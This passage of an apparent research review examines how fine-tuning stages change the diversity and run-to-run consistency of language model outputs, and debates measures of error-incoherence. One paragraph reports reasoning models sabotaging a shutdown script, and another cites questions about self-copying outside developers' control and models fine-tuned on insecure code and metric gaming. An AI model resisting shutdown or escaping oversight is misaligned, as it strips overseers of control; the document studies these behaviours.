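If a response's opening words account for much of the narrowing, SFT is a likely cause, since it is usually where a model first learns to imitate assistant-style responses. Yang and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, an open model family with published checkpoints from intermediate stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate open RLHF pipeline, SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then brought it down to about 2.17. SFT therefore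 caused about nine-tenths of the fall in that pipeline, and reinforcement learning with PPO reduced the branching factor no more than DPO did. An iterative form of DPO, which gathers new preference judgments on the model's latest outputs, preserved more diversity.

The figures for each stage all come from one task, writing stories from 11 plot prompts. They show that RLHF isn't always the main cause of reduced diversity, but they are too limited to show which stage usually is.

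### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed breakdown is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They examined 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. The checkpoints belong to three lineages:

- Think is a reasoning model. Its developers applied SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then RLVR without a KL penalty.
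- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three kinds of training, but its SFT data came from a wider set of sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning traces.
- RL-Zero is a group of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, covering summarization, programming, reasoning, instruction following, stories and value-laden questions. They compared only the final answers, excluding any reasoning trace. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between vectors that represent the meanings of answers to the same prompt, so identical answers score zero. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

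| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model itself. This second round of SFT made the model's answers more varied, reducing the loss to 38%.

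The percentages also understate DPO's effect on Instruct. Instruct had 62% of the base model's diversity left when DPO began, and DPO removed more than a third of that. In Think, DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity.

The loss of diversity varied widely between tasks. Think kept 62% of the base model's diversity on geometry problems, but only 20% on one set of news summaries and 22% on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Overall, the effective number of distinct answers among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in both finished models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1. At a temperature of 1, the base model's diversity would have been about an eighth higher and the losses slightly larger.

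Vocabulary did not narrow in the same way. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model told similar stories in varied words. (Some of the rise may reflect less repetition within each story, since base models often loop.)

Answers that this method scores as similar in meaning can still take different positions. Karouzos and colleagues also used a language-inference model to check whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other. On PRISM, contradictions still slightly outweighed implications among Think's answers, even though 78% of the diversity of meaning was gone. Among Instruct's answers, implications outweighed contradictions. They could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of views or incoherence. Either would be a problem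 for someone relying on repeated decisions, and the average distance between answers does not reveal it.

### Training data as the explanation

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training data. Two teacher models from related lineages produce only a small part of the possible answers, and a model that imitates them well produces the same small part. Broader sources leave more variety after SFT, so DPO has more to remove. DPO changes the model most when the model distinguishes sharply between the preferred and rejected responses, and changes it only weakly once SFT has concentrated both in the same narrow region.

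This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because Think and Instruct also differ in their starting checkpoints, in whether the examples contain reasoning, and in the kinds of task covered. Karouzos and colleagues say only that the stage at which diversity collapses varies with data composition, and they call for direct tests. The two lineages also finish within four percentage points of each other, so at least in this family, the data seem to affect when diversity is lost more than how much is lost.

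Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) come closer to a controlled test in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models toward one side, keeping that side fixed while varying the training method. SFT, DPO and RLHF all moved the models' default answers toward it. With SFT, models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift carried over to topics absent from training and appeared even when the base model had leaned the other way. The positions models took when answering in their own words, rated by another language model on a seven-point scale, also moved toward the trained side. With more training, the models became harder to steer toward the opposing view by explicit instruction.

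One-sided data can therefore narrow a model under any of the usual methods, though these experiments used deliberately extreme data. A model can also change its default answer without becoming more consistent. The multiple-choice test counted only which of the two answers was more probable, so it would record a changed default if the probability of the trained side rose from 40% to 60%, even though the model would be no more consistent than before.

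### What reinforcement learning did in Olmo 3

The RLVR stage had little effect on diversity on average, but in Think it restored some, mostly in programming and summarization. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training without a KL penalty let the model return to kinds of answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed.

GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, is the clear exception. On this task, Instruct's reinforcement-learning (RL) stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, by far the largest loss at any RL stage that followed SFT and DPO. The paper's explanation is that rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy. More than half of the loss reversed an increase from DPO, which had raised diversity from 0.105 after SFT to 0.141. RL then lowered it to 0.078, well below the SFT level. GSM8K accounts for about half of Instruct's average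 RL loss, which would be about 2% without it.

The 93% of diversity that RL-Zero kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because these runs changed the base model rather little, and a model that changes little will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, for instance, their accuracy stayed between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model.

Three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, without any SFT or DPO. One was trained with a general reward, one with a reward for following instructions and one with a reward for working code. The type of reward also made some difference to average diversity across all tasks, with the instruction-following model keeping 99% of the base model's diversity and the first code model keeping 88%.

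### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Some loss of diversity occurs simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two correct answers to a question are 0.05 apart on average, and any pair that includes a wrong answer is 0.30 apart. If the model is right half the time, both answers are correct in 25% of pairs, and the average distance is 0.24. If accuracy rises to 90%, both are correct in 81% of pairs, and the average falls to 0.10. Measured diversity has dropped by more than half, although the correct answers vary as much as before.

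To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 responses and over the correct ones alone. If diversity falls just as far among correct responses, the model has narrowed its range of good solutions, but if it falls only in the full set, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. The last column below shows the fall among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses, calculated from their published figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

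| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers only, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
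| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost diversity consisted of errors. On IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy the instructions, almost all of the loss was real narrowing. Mathematics fell in between. The paper's text gives 38% as the share of real narrowing on MBPP, but the published diversity figures imply 62%, so 38% is probably the share due to errors.

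These shares are approximate. Diversity among correct answers can be calculated only for prompts with at least two correct answers, so the weaker base model's figure leaves out many hard questions that Instruct can answer. If hard questions allow more varied solutions, the comparison understates how much the range of correct solutions has shrunk. The size of the drop also depends on how distance is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their text, diversity fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct, a much smaller drop than with the text measure.

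Repeated runs agree more often on the result when wrong answers disappear, but they may not when correct solutions only become more alike, because two different derivations of the same number already counted as the same decision.

### How far reinforcement learning causes the collapse

Among the models with public checkpoints, SFT caused most of the diversity loss in Think, the smaller OLMo-2 and the open RLHF pipeline. DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did in the larger OLMo-2, and it removed a substantial part of Instruct's diversity. These results do not support the general claim that reinforcement learning causes the collapse. RLHF can still reduce diversity below the level SFT leaves, as Kirk and colleagues found, but SFT may already have lowered that level a long way.

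Reinforcement learning can considerably reduce the diversity of a model's answers on its own, as results on GSM8K and Alpaca show. Olmo 3's RL stage used about 105,000 prompts on a small model, and a longer stage might reduce diversity more. Most developers don't publish the intermediate checkpoints needed to test this.

The small losses under RLVR can be consistent with the training runs of Cui, Jin and their colleagues, in which token entropy fell close to zero. Token entropy covers every token the model writes, including its reasoning, while Karouzos and colleagues discarded the reasoning and compared the meaning of final answers. A model that settles on one of several equivalent phrasings loses token entropy but almost no diversity of meaning. Olmo 3 shows signs of this. During the RL stage, final answers became more uniform in wording on nearly all tasks, while Think's became more varied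 in meaning on most of them.

Sampling settings can also hide a fall in entropy. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.6, these become about 0.975 and 0.025. Karouzos and colleagues used a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which would then exclude the second token. If reinforcement learning raises the first probability from 0.90 to 0.99, entropy at temperature 1 drops from 0.33 nats to 0.06, but the text sampled with these settings stays the same.

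The starting points also differ. Cui and colleagues began reinforcement learning from base models, whereas Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models had already lost most of their diversity before it started. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure token entropy, so their results don't show whether it collapsed during Olmo 3's RL stage.

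## Do repeated decisions agree more after fine-tuning?

Training can make a model's repeated decisions agree more often without making them more accurate. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Pure sharpening makes the likelier answer to each question even more likely. If training raises each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to one, the model answers the first question correctly 97% of the time and the second 3% of the time. (Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect on a one-token answer.) The chance that two runs disagree falls from 0.42 to 0.06 on each question, but average accuracy stays at 50%.

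Fine-tuning with a reward for correctness and a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the correct answer by the same factor on every question. The last row below uses a factor of 20.

| | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Average accuracy | Disagreement on 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.42 and 0.42 |
| Pure sharpening | 97% | 3% | 50% | 0.06 and 0.06 |
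| Reward for correctness | 98% | 90% | 94% | 0.04 and 0.19 |

A strong enough reward improves accuracy and agreement together. With a factor of 2, the model would be right on the second question 46% of the time, and disagreement on that question would rise to 0.50. Neither method rewards agreement itself, but developers can also train for it directly.

Sharpening never changes the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. As sharpening increases, accuracy approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, which is roughly the original model's accuracy under majority vote. If a fine-tuned model does much better than that, fine-tuning must have changed some of its modal answers. Sharpening also makes repeated sampling less useful to anyone who can check answers and keep the good ones. In the example, the chance of getting at least one correct answer to the second question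 in eight tries drops from 94% to 23%.

### School mathematics before and after tuning

GSM8K suits this comparison because its word problems have numerical answers. Karouzos and colleagues gave each Olmo 3 model 16 tries at each of 500 problems, and every model solved 94–97% of them at least once. But on a single try, the base model was right 56% of the time, the six RL-Zero models 50–61%, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. The researchers conclude that the models differ more in reliability than in what they can solve.

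The published figures don't include how often two runs disagree, but they do limit what that rate could be. If the most common answer to a question has probability p, two runs disagree at least 1 − p of the time. Voting beats a single answer only on questions where the most common answer is correct and some runs miss it. The gain on such a question is 1 − p, so average disagreement is at least the overall gain from voting. It is at most 1 minus the square of average accuracy, because two correct answers always match. The last column below gives both limits.

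| Olmo 3 model, on GSM8K | Average accuracy over 16 answers | Accuracy of the majority vote | Run-to-run disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52% | 80% | 0.28 to 0.73 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 50–61% | 75–84% | at least 0.22 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 73% | 84% | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| Instruct, finished | 80% | 88% | 0.08 to 0.36 |
| Think, after SFT | 92% | 93% | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Think, finished | 93% | 93% | 0.00 to 0.14 |

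(The base model's average over 16 answers is a little lower than its 56% on a single answer. The lower limits assume that the vote counted every sample, including any without a readable answer.)

Two runs of the base model disagree at least 28% of the time, and two runs of Think at most 14%, so post-training at least halved disagreement on these problems. Sharpening alone can't explain Think's 93% accuracy on single answers, because the base model reaches only 80% by majority vote. Instruct's single answers are about as accurate as the base model's majority votes, which sharpening could explain. But Instruct's own majority votes reach 88%, so its most common answers must have improved too.

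Reinforcement learning contributed little to Think's result on GSM8K. SFT had already brought the model to 92%, DPO lowered it to 85%, and RLVR raised it to 93%. Repeated answers from the RL-Zero models, which were trained without SFT or DPO, still disagreed at least 22% of the time.

Instruct's results in algebra are better evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable. Its accuracy on a single answer rose from 51% after DPO to 71% after RLVR, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries barely changed, from 81.6% to 81.2%. Its average success rate on the problems it solved at least once rose from about 63% to 87%.

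Karouzos and colleagues also report a "consistency" score on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions. The score rises from 46.5% in the base model to 81.8% in Instruct, but it is within three percentage points of single-response accuracy for every model they tested, so it probably tracks average success and is weak evidence about agreement.

### Further reinforcement learning on a few problems

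In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) applied further reinforcement learning to models that could already reason. They took small models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model and trained them with PPO on only eight mathematics problems. They mainly wanted to shorten the responses, but they also compared accuracy at temperature 0.6 with accuracy at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token.

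On the 500 problems in MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model originally scored 84% at temperature 0.6 and 70% at temperature 0. After the extra training, it scored 81% at both. On AIME 2024, its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30% at temperature 0.6 and rose from 13.3% to 23.3% at temperature 0. The temperature-0 figures come from one attempt at each of 30 problems, so the model went from solving four problems to solving seven.

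The model's most likely path through a problem had become nearly as good as a typical sampled path. Fatemi and colleagues call this robustness, which differs from agreement between runs because a model can score 81% at both temperatures and solve different problems each time. Accuracy at the higher temperature fell slightly on both tests.

In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on only four problems raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 33% to 63%. Such a large gain doesn't necessarily make runs agree more. If the model had the same chance of success on every problem, the probability that one of two runs succeeds and the other fails would be 0.45 before training and 0.47 after. This probability is highest at a success rate of 50%, so a model whose success rate rises from below 50% to above it may be no more consistent. In practice, success rates differ from problem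 to problem, so average accuracy alone can't show whether agreement improved.

### Agreement as evidence of correctness

People who sample a model several times often trust an answer more if it keeps coming back. How much they should trust it depends on how the model responds to questions it can't answer reliably. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly every time, and on the rest it picks at random among ten answers, one of which is correct. If two runs agree, their answer has a 98% chance of being right. If fine-tuning then makes the model settle on one wrong answer to each question it used to guess, its runs will always agree, but their answer will have only an 80% chance of being right. Disagreement between runs will no longer help identify the questions the model can't answer reliably.

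Jin and colleagues found overconfidence after GRPO, which is a change in this direction. Training raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. The overconfidence was greater when entropy collapse was more severe. It was strongest when they gave the entropy bonus a negative coefficient, which rewards low entropy, and weakened as they raised the coefficient to 0.001 and then 0.002.

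Agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence of correctness after this kind of training. This is an inference, because Jin and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of whole responses rather than agreement between final answers. Incorrect responses could each become more predictable and still end in different answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* supports the inference more directly, since it found that final answers to hard questions often concentrated on wrong ones.

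TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, shows something close to pure sharpening. The finished Olmo 3 models were right on 8–9% of single answers, compared with 10% for the base model. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 fell from 28.5% to between 19% and 20%. Majority voting lowered accuracy for every model, including the base model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to models settling on the misconception. (Scores this low for every model suggest strict scoring, so the comparison between models is more informative than the levels.)

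Different models can also agree more without becoming more accurate. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on medical calculations. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from each model's reasoning, then gave the reasoning to five other models. With reasoning from the trained Llama model, agreement among the five rose from 25% to 46%, and their accuracy rose from 25% to 44%. With reasoning from the trained DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but accuracy stayed at about 30%.

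Resampling a finished model also can't show how much its behavior depends on chance during training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that how often models disclose their own failures can vary far more between repeated reinforcement-learning runs than their ability at the task. Even runs that continue from the same training state can diverge. If one finished model disclosed a failure in all 20 samples and another from the same recipe disclosed it in none, each would look perfectly consistent by itself. Penalizing movement away from the reference model on failed responses reduced the variation considerably. The penalty lowered task performance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with 7-billion-parameter models showed a slight gain.

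A model can also give steady answers that contradict each other across related questions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the probability of a claim, such as one reported by a news source with a known track record. In separate calls, the models gave the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. Under the law of total probability, these later answers determine what the first should be. Potash repeated some questions in three wordings, which separated mismatches that come and go from those that persist.

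GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average mismatch, 0.26 in log-odds, or about six percentage points for a probability near 50%. The part that persisted across repeated answers was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's error, but Gemini's judgments would still conflict. Both are finished models, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning caused either kind of error.

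### Moral choices before and after tuning

Most real decisions have no known correct answer. A direct test of whether fine-tuning makes them more consistent would involve giving a model the same dilemma or gamble many times, before and after each training stage, and counting how often its choices match.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses suitable models for such a test, but it doesn't measure whether repeated decisions agree. It measures how much more probability Olmo 3 gives to breaking a moral rule when it acts in a scenario than when it only judges the scenario. This gap was 0.041 for the base model on 359 scenarios and 0.015 after SFT on all 586. The smaller gap may not reflect an improvement, because the base model was prompted in plain text and the tuned model in its own chat format, and the paper warns against treating the two results as a validated comparison. Even a model that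 acts and judges alike on average could still choose differently from run to run.

Base models are hard to include in these comparisons because of how they format their output. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares only the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo, because reliable evaluation requires a model that follows instructions consistently. A base model may continue a dilemma as a story or list more dilemmas. If researchers count those continuations as different decisions, tuning will seem to make the model's moral choices more consistent when it has only taught the model to answer the question.

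*Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across four model families, "ethical entropy" averaged 0.70 nats in less-aligned models and 0.12 in instruction-tuned ones. The lower entropy means steadier decisions only if it is computed separately for each question, because entropy pooled over many questions also falls when a model starts to treat different questions alike.

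*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that the random variation in one model's choices about who should receive a kidney did not appear to match the differences between people. Making a model's moral answers less varied therefore doesn't necessarily make them less representative of those differences.

### Contradictions that ambiguity and indifference can't excuse

Graham and colleagues repeatedly sampled finished models' answers to questions about values, advice and the models themselves, and tried to rule out ambiguity and indifference as explanations for conflicting answers.

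Their example of ambiguity comes from earlier experiments in which reasoning models were told to finish a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script. Later work found that this resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The models may have been resolving an unclear instruction differently in each run, rather than acting on the drive for self-preservation that the sabotage seemed to show.

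Indifference can produce the same kind of spread. Other researchers asked models which country's citizens to save, and the models chose each country with some probability. When a later study added a neutral option to similar comparisons, GPT-4o picked it every time. A model with no preference still has to name a country if the format requires one, and weak associations may determine which.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously better answer. One is whether it's fine to drive home after four beers. Another is what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Models answer in their own words and have room to reason, so they can respond that a question is unclear. Responding that way every time counts as one consistent position.

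For each of the 175 questions, another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a model's 20 answers together and grouped them so that different groups held incompatible positions. The spread is the entropy of the answers' distribution across those groups. This judge made no errors on 87 artificial sets whose correct grouping was known. A second, much smaller judge agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several.

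The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06 nats. A model would score about the same if it gave one dissenting answer out of 20 on three in ten questions and none on the others. Two runs of such a model would conflict about 3% of the time. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced only one position.

Narrow fine-tuning made the answers much less consistent. The fine-tuned models all started from GPT-4.1, and most were copies of models that safety researchers had built to study how bad behavior spreads. Their training data included code with hidden security flaws, tricks for gaming a metric, facts that match Hitler's biography, and economics answers with a political slant. Their answers varied more than the chat models' answers, by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. Asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while the model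 trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

Decisions would probably scatter this way if the new training only partly replaced the old behavior, leaving them split between the two. Graham and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a model that admits to bad behavior in one run and claims noble motives for it in the next. They suspect the original model's strong tendency toward harmless behavior is still active and mixes with the new tendency.

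Varying the prompt did not account for most of the spread. In a smaller test, the same models answered 20 factual questions under three framings, for example with a tip, a threat or neither. Wherever the spread was appreciable, answers varied several times as much between runs under the same framing as between framings.

Loss of ability may explain part of the result. The models trained on insecure code and on gaming metrics were the least consistent, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 16 and 20 percentage points. Most of the other fine-tunes lost no accuracy but were still less consistent than the chat models. Graham and colleagues reduced the spread by 0.16 to 0.33 nats by adding more detailed reasoning to the training answers in the three models where they tried it, but the spread stayed above the level of the chat models. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought it down to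 that level for the two economics models. The narrowness of the data may therefore matter more than fine-tuning itself, though they ran only a few trials of each remedy.

The questions also favor the chat models somewhat. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question largely matches what post-training teaches, and that a low score doesn't guarantee that a model is coherent. They also dispute evidence, in the same paper, that larger models are less consistent.

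The narrow fine-tunes all used supervised training, so their results refute the general claim that fine-tuning makes decisions more consistent, but they don't test reinforcement learning. The chat models had gone through several kinds of post-training, and without their earlier checkpoints, it's impossible to tell how much any one stage contributed to their low spread.

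## Do more capable models become more consistent, or does it depend on the measure?

Larger models tend to repeat their answers more often than smaller ones, but on hard questions, inconsistency can account for a larger share of their remaining errors. Both trends can appear in the same data, and two research teams have drawn seemingly contradictory conclusions from one set of results.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers never intended, or it might be a "hot mess" that acts erratically and serves no goal. To compare these possibilities, they split a model's errors into consistent and inconsistent parts.

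### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. A model that answers B every time makes a consistent mistake, which statisticians call bias. If its answers are scattered over A, B and C, some of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues use decompositions of the form

error = bias² + variance,

and define error-incoherence as total variance divided by total error, where both totals run over all the questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variation.

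Their main version measures error as −ln f(correct), where f is the probability distribution over the answer options in one run. Averaged over runs, this splits into

KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f).

Here y gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and f̄ is the geometric mean of the distributions from all the runs, rescaled to sum to 1. The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after combining a very large number of runs this way, and the second term is the variance.

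Hägele and colleagues measured variance by sampling at least 30 answers per question from each fixed model, whereas textbook uses of this decomposition retrain the model several times. On multiple-choice exams, they also varied the example questions in the prompt, taking three answers for each of ten sets of examples. The variance on these exams therefore includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as differences between identical runs.

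### Model size and question difficulty

To study the effect of model size, they tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They sorted the questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. They treated length as a sign of difficulty because accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning.

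Accuracy rose with model size in every group of questions, and fastest on the hardest. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every difficulty, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the larger models' remaining errors on those questions.

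On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also rose with model size in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3, both open-weight families.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task, where bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. They wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function, and recorded its path from 20,000 random starting points. They then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step. Each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The small transformers lost the correct path and stalled, which limited how far their end points scattered.

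The variance in this experiment is between different starting points, not between repeated runs from the same one. The transformers always chose their most likely token, so the same starting point would lead to the same end point every time.

The paper's remaining evidence on capability is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence, and the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the survey and co-wrote the paper, considers two of the paper's three comparisons, the survey and the artificial task, to show a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. The third comparison, the only one that repeatedly sampled language models' answers, had mixed results.

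### Four other measures on the same data

Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data for all three model families. They kept the original measure and added four others:

- answer entropy, the entropy of the distribution of answers to a question
- self-disagreement, the chance that two samples differ, which is D
- flip rate, the share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer
- lapse rate, how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

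On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The four measures also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, both overall and on its hardest fifth.

The two sets of results are compatible. Variance can fall while its share of the error rises, as long as bias falls faster. Graham and colleagues show how readily this happens when each sample is a single letter. The analysis code replaces zero probabilities with about 10⁻¹², because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A wrong letter then adds about 27.6 to the error and a correct one adds almost nothing. If p_g is the share of samples with the correct answer and p_m the share with the most common answer, then approximately

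error = 27.6 (1 − p_g), bias² = 27.6 (p_m − p_g), variance = 27.6 (1 − p_m).

When the model's most common answer is correct, p_m equals p_g, so the bias is zero and the whole error counts as variance, however rarely the model is wrong. Over a set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of samples that are wrong.

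For example, suppose a weak model answers each of 5 questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer to each of 5 others. A strong model answers each of the 10 questions correctly 95% of the time. If each model answers every question 20 times, the weak model departs from its usual answer in 20 of 200 samples and is wrong in 120. The strong model departs from its usual answer in 10 samples, and those are its only errors.

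| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 95% |
| Answer entropy (nats) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Self-disagreement | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Flip rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Lapse rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.17 | 1 |

(The entropy and self-disagreement figures assume that each question has only one alternative answer.)

The strong model is more consistent on all four other measures, but it has the highest possible error-incoherence. Error-incoherence can also rise when consistency doesn't change. The weak model always gets five questions wrong. If it learned to answer two of them correctly every time, its flip rate would stay at 0.10, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.17 to 0.25.

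Graham and colleagues ran the published code on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right 8 times out of 9 scored 1, while one that gave the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 scored 0.125. A model that split its answers evenly among the options scored 0.94. They argue that this way of scoring could by itself produce the reported trend with model size.

### The case for the ratio

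Hägele and colleagues explain in a blog post about their paper that they care about what a model's remaining errors look like, "rather than how frequently they occur". They did not intend error-incoherence to measure how often a model is inconsistent, and they note in the paper that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence.

On this reading, the strong model's score of 1 is correct. Its usual answer is always right, so it errs only when it departs from that answer. Most of the weak model's errors would recur however many times someone asked. A developer might well want to know which kind of error remains, but can't tell from the flip rate.

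The ratio doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence, if incoherence means inconsistent behavior. A model that makes one random error in a million answers also scores 1, so the ratio could stay at 1 even if inconsistency almost disappeared.

Hägele and colleagues also report similar results with three different decompositions, so the findings don't depend on the logarithms, but this doesn't answer the objection. One of the alternatives uses the Brier score, the squared distance between a model's answer and the correct one. For single-letter answers, the Brier variance is exactly D, and the error is twice the share of wrong answers. The ratio is therefore 0.13 for the weak model in the example and 0.95 for the strong one. The third decomposition counts each answer as right or wrong, and its variance is the flip rate. Its terms don't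 add up across a set of questions, so the paper reports its bias and variance separately and gives no ratio.

Graham and colleagues' measures are also limited, because higher accuracy tends to lower them. A model that is right 95% of the time can't give different answers in more than about 10% of pairs of runs. Their results show that larger models are more consistent overall, but this may be only because larger models answer more questions correctly. The results don't show whether larger models are more consistent on the questions they get wrong.

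### Repeated answers from small and large models

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, gave models each question from MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU, ten times with an identical prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows their results at temperature 1. The last column is calculated from their published percentages, which are rounded.

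| Model, in the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues | Average accuracy | Questions with a consistent answer | Questions it got wrong | Share of those with a consistent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 11% | 44% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 62% | 50% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47% | 34% | 52% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68% | 98% | 31% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 94% | 20% | 80% |
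| Qwen2.5 72B | 82% | 87% | 17% | 59% |

(A question counts as wrong here if the model consistently chose a wrong option, or if its answers varied and the correct one was not among the most frequent.)

The three large models were much more consistent than the three small ones, including in their mistakes. When Llama 3.3 70B got a question wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten, while the small models' wrong answers mostly varied. Hägele and colleagues reported the opposite trend for hard questions, but this result fits their finding that error-incoherence falls with size on easy ones. An important difference between the tests is that Pinhanez and colleagues collected only the first few tokens of each response, so the models had no room to reason before choosing, while the Qwen3 models reasoned first.

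Mixtral was the most consistent of the large models and also the least accurate. It answered 98% of the questions consistently, and more than a quarter of all its answers were consistent mistakes.

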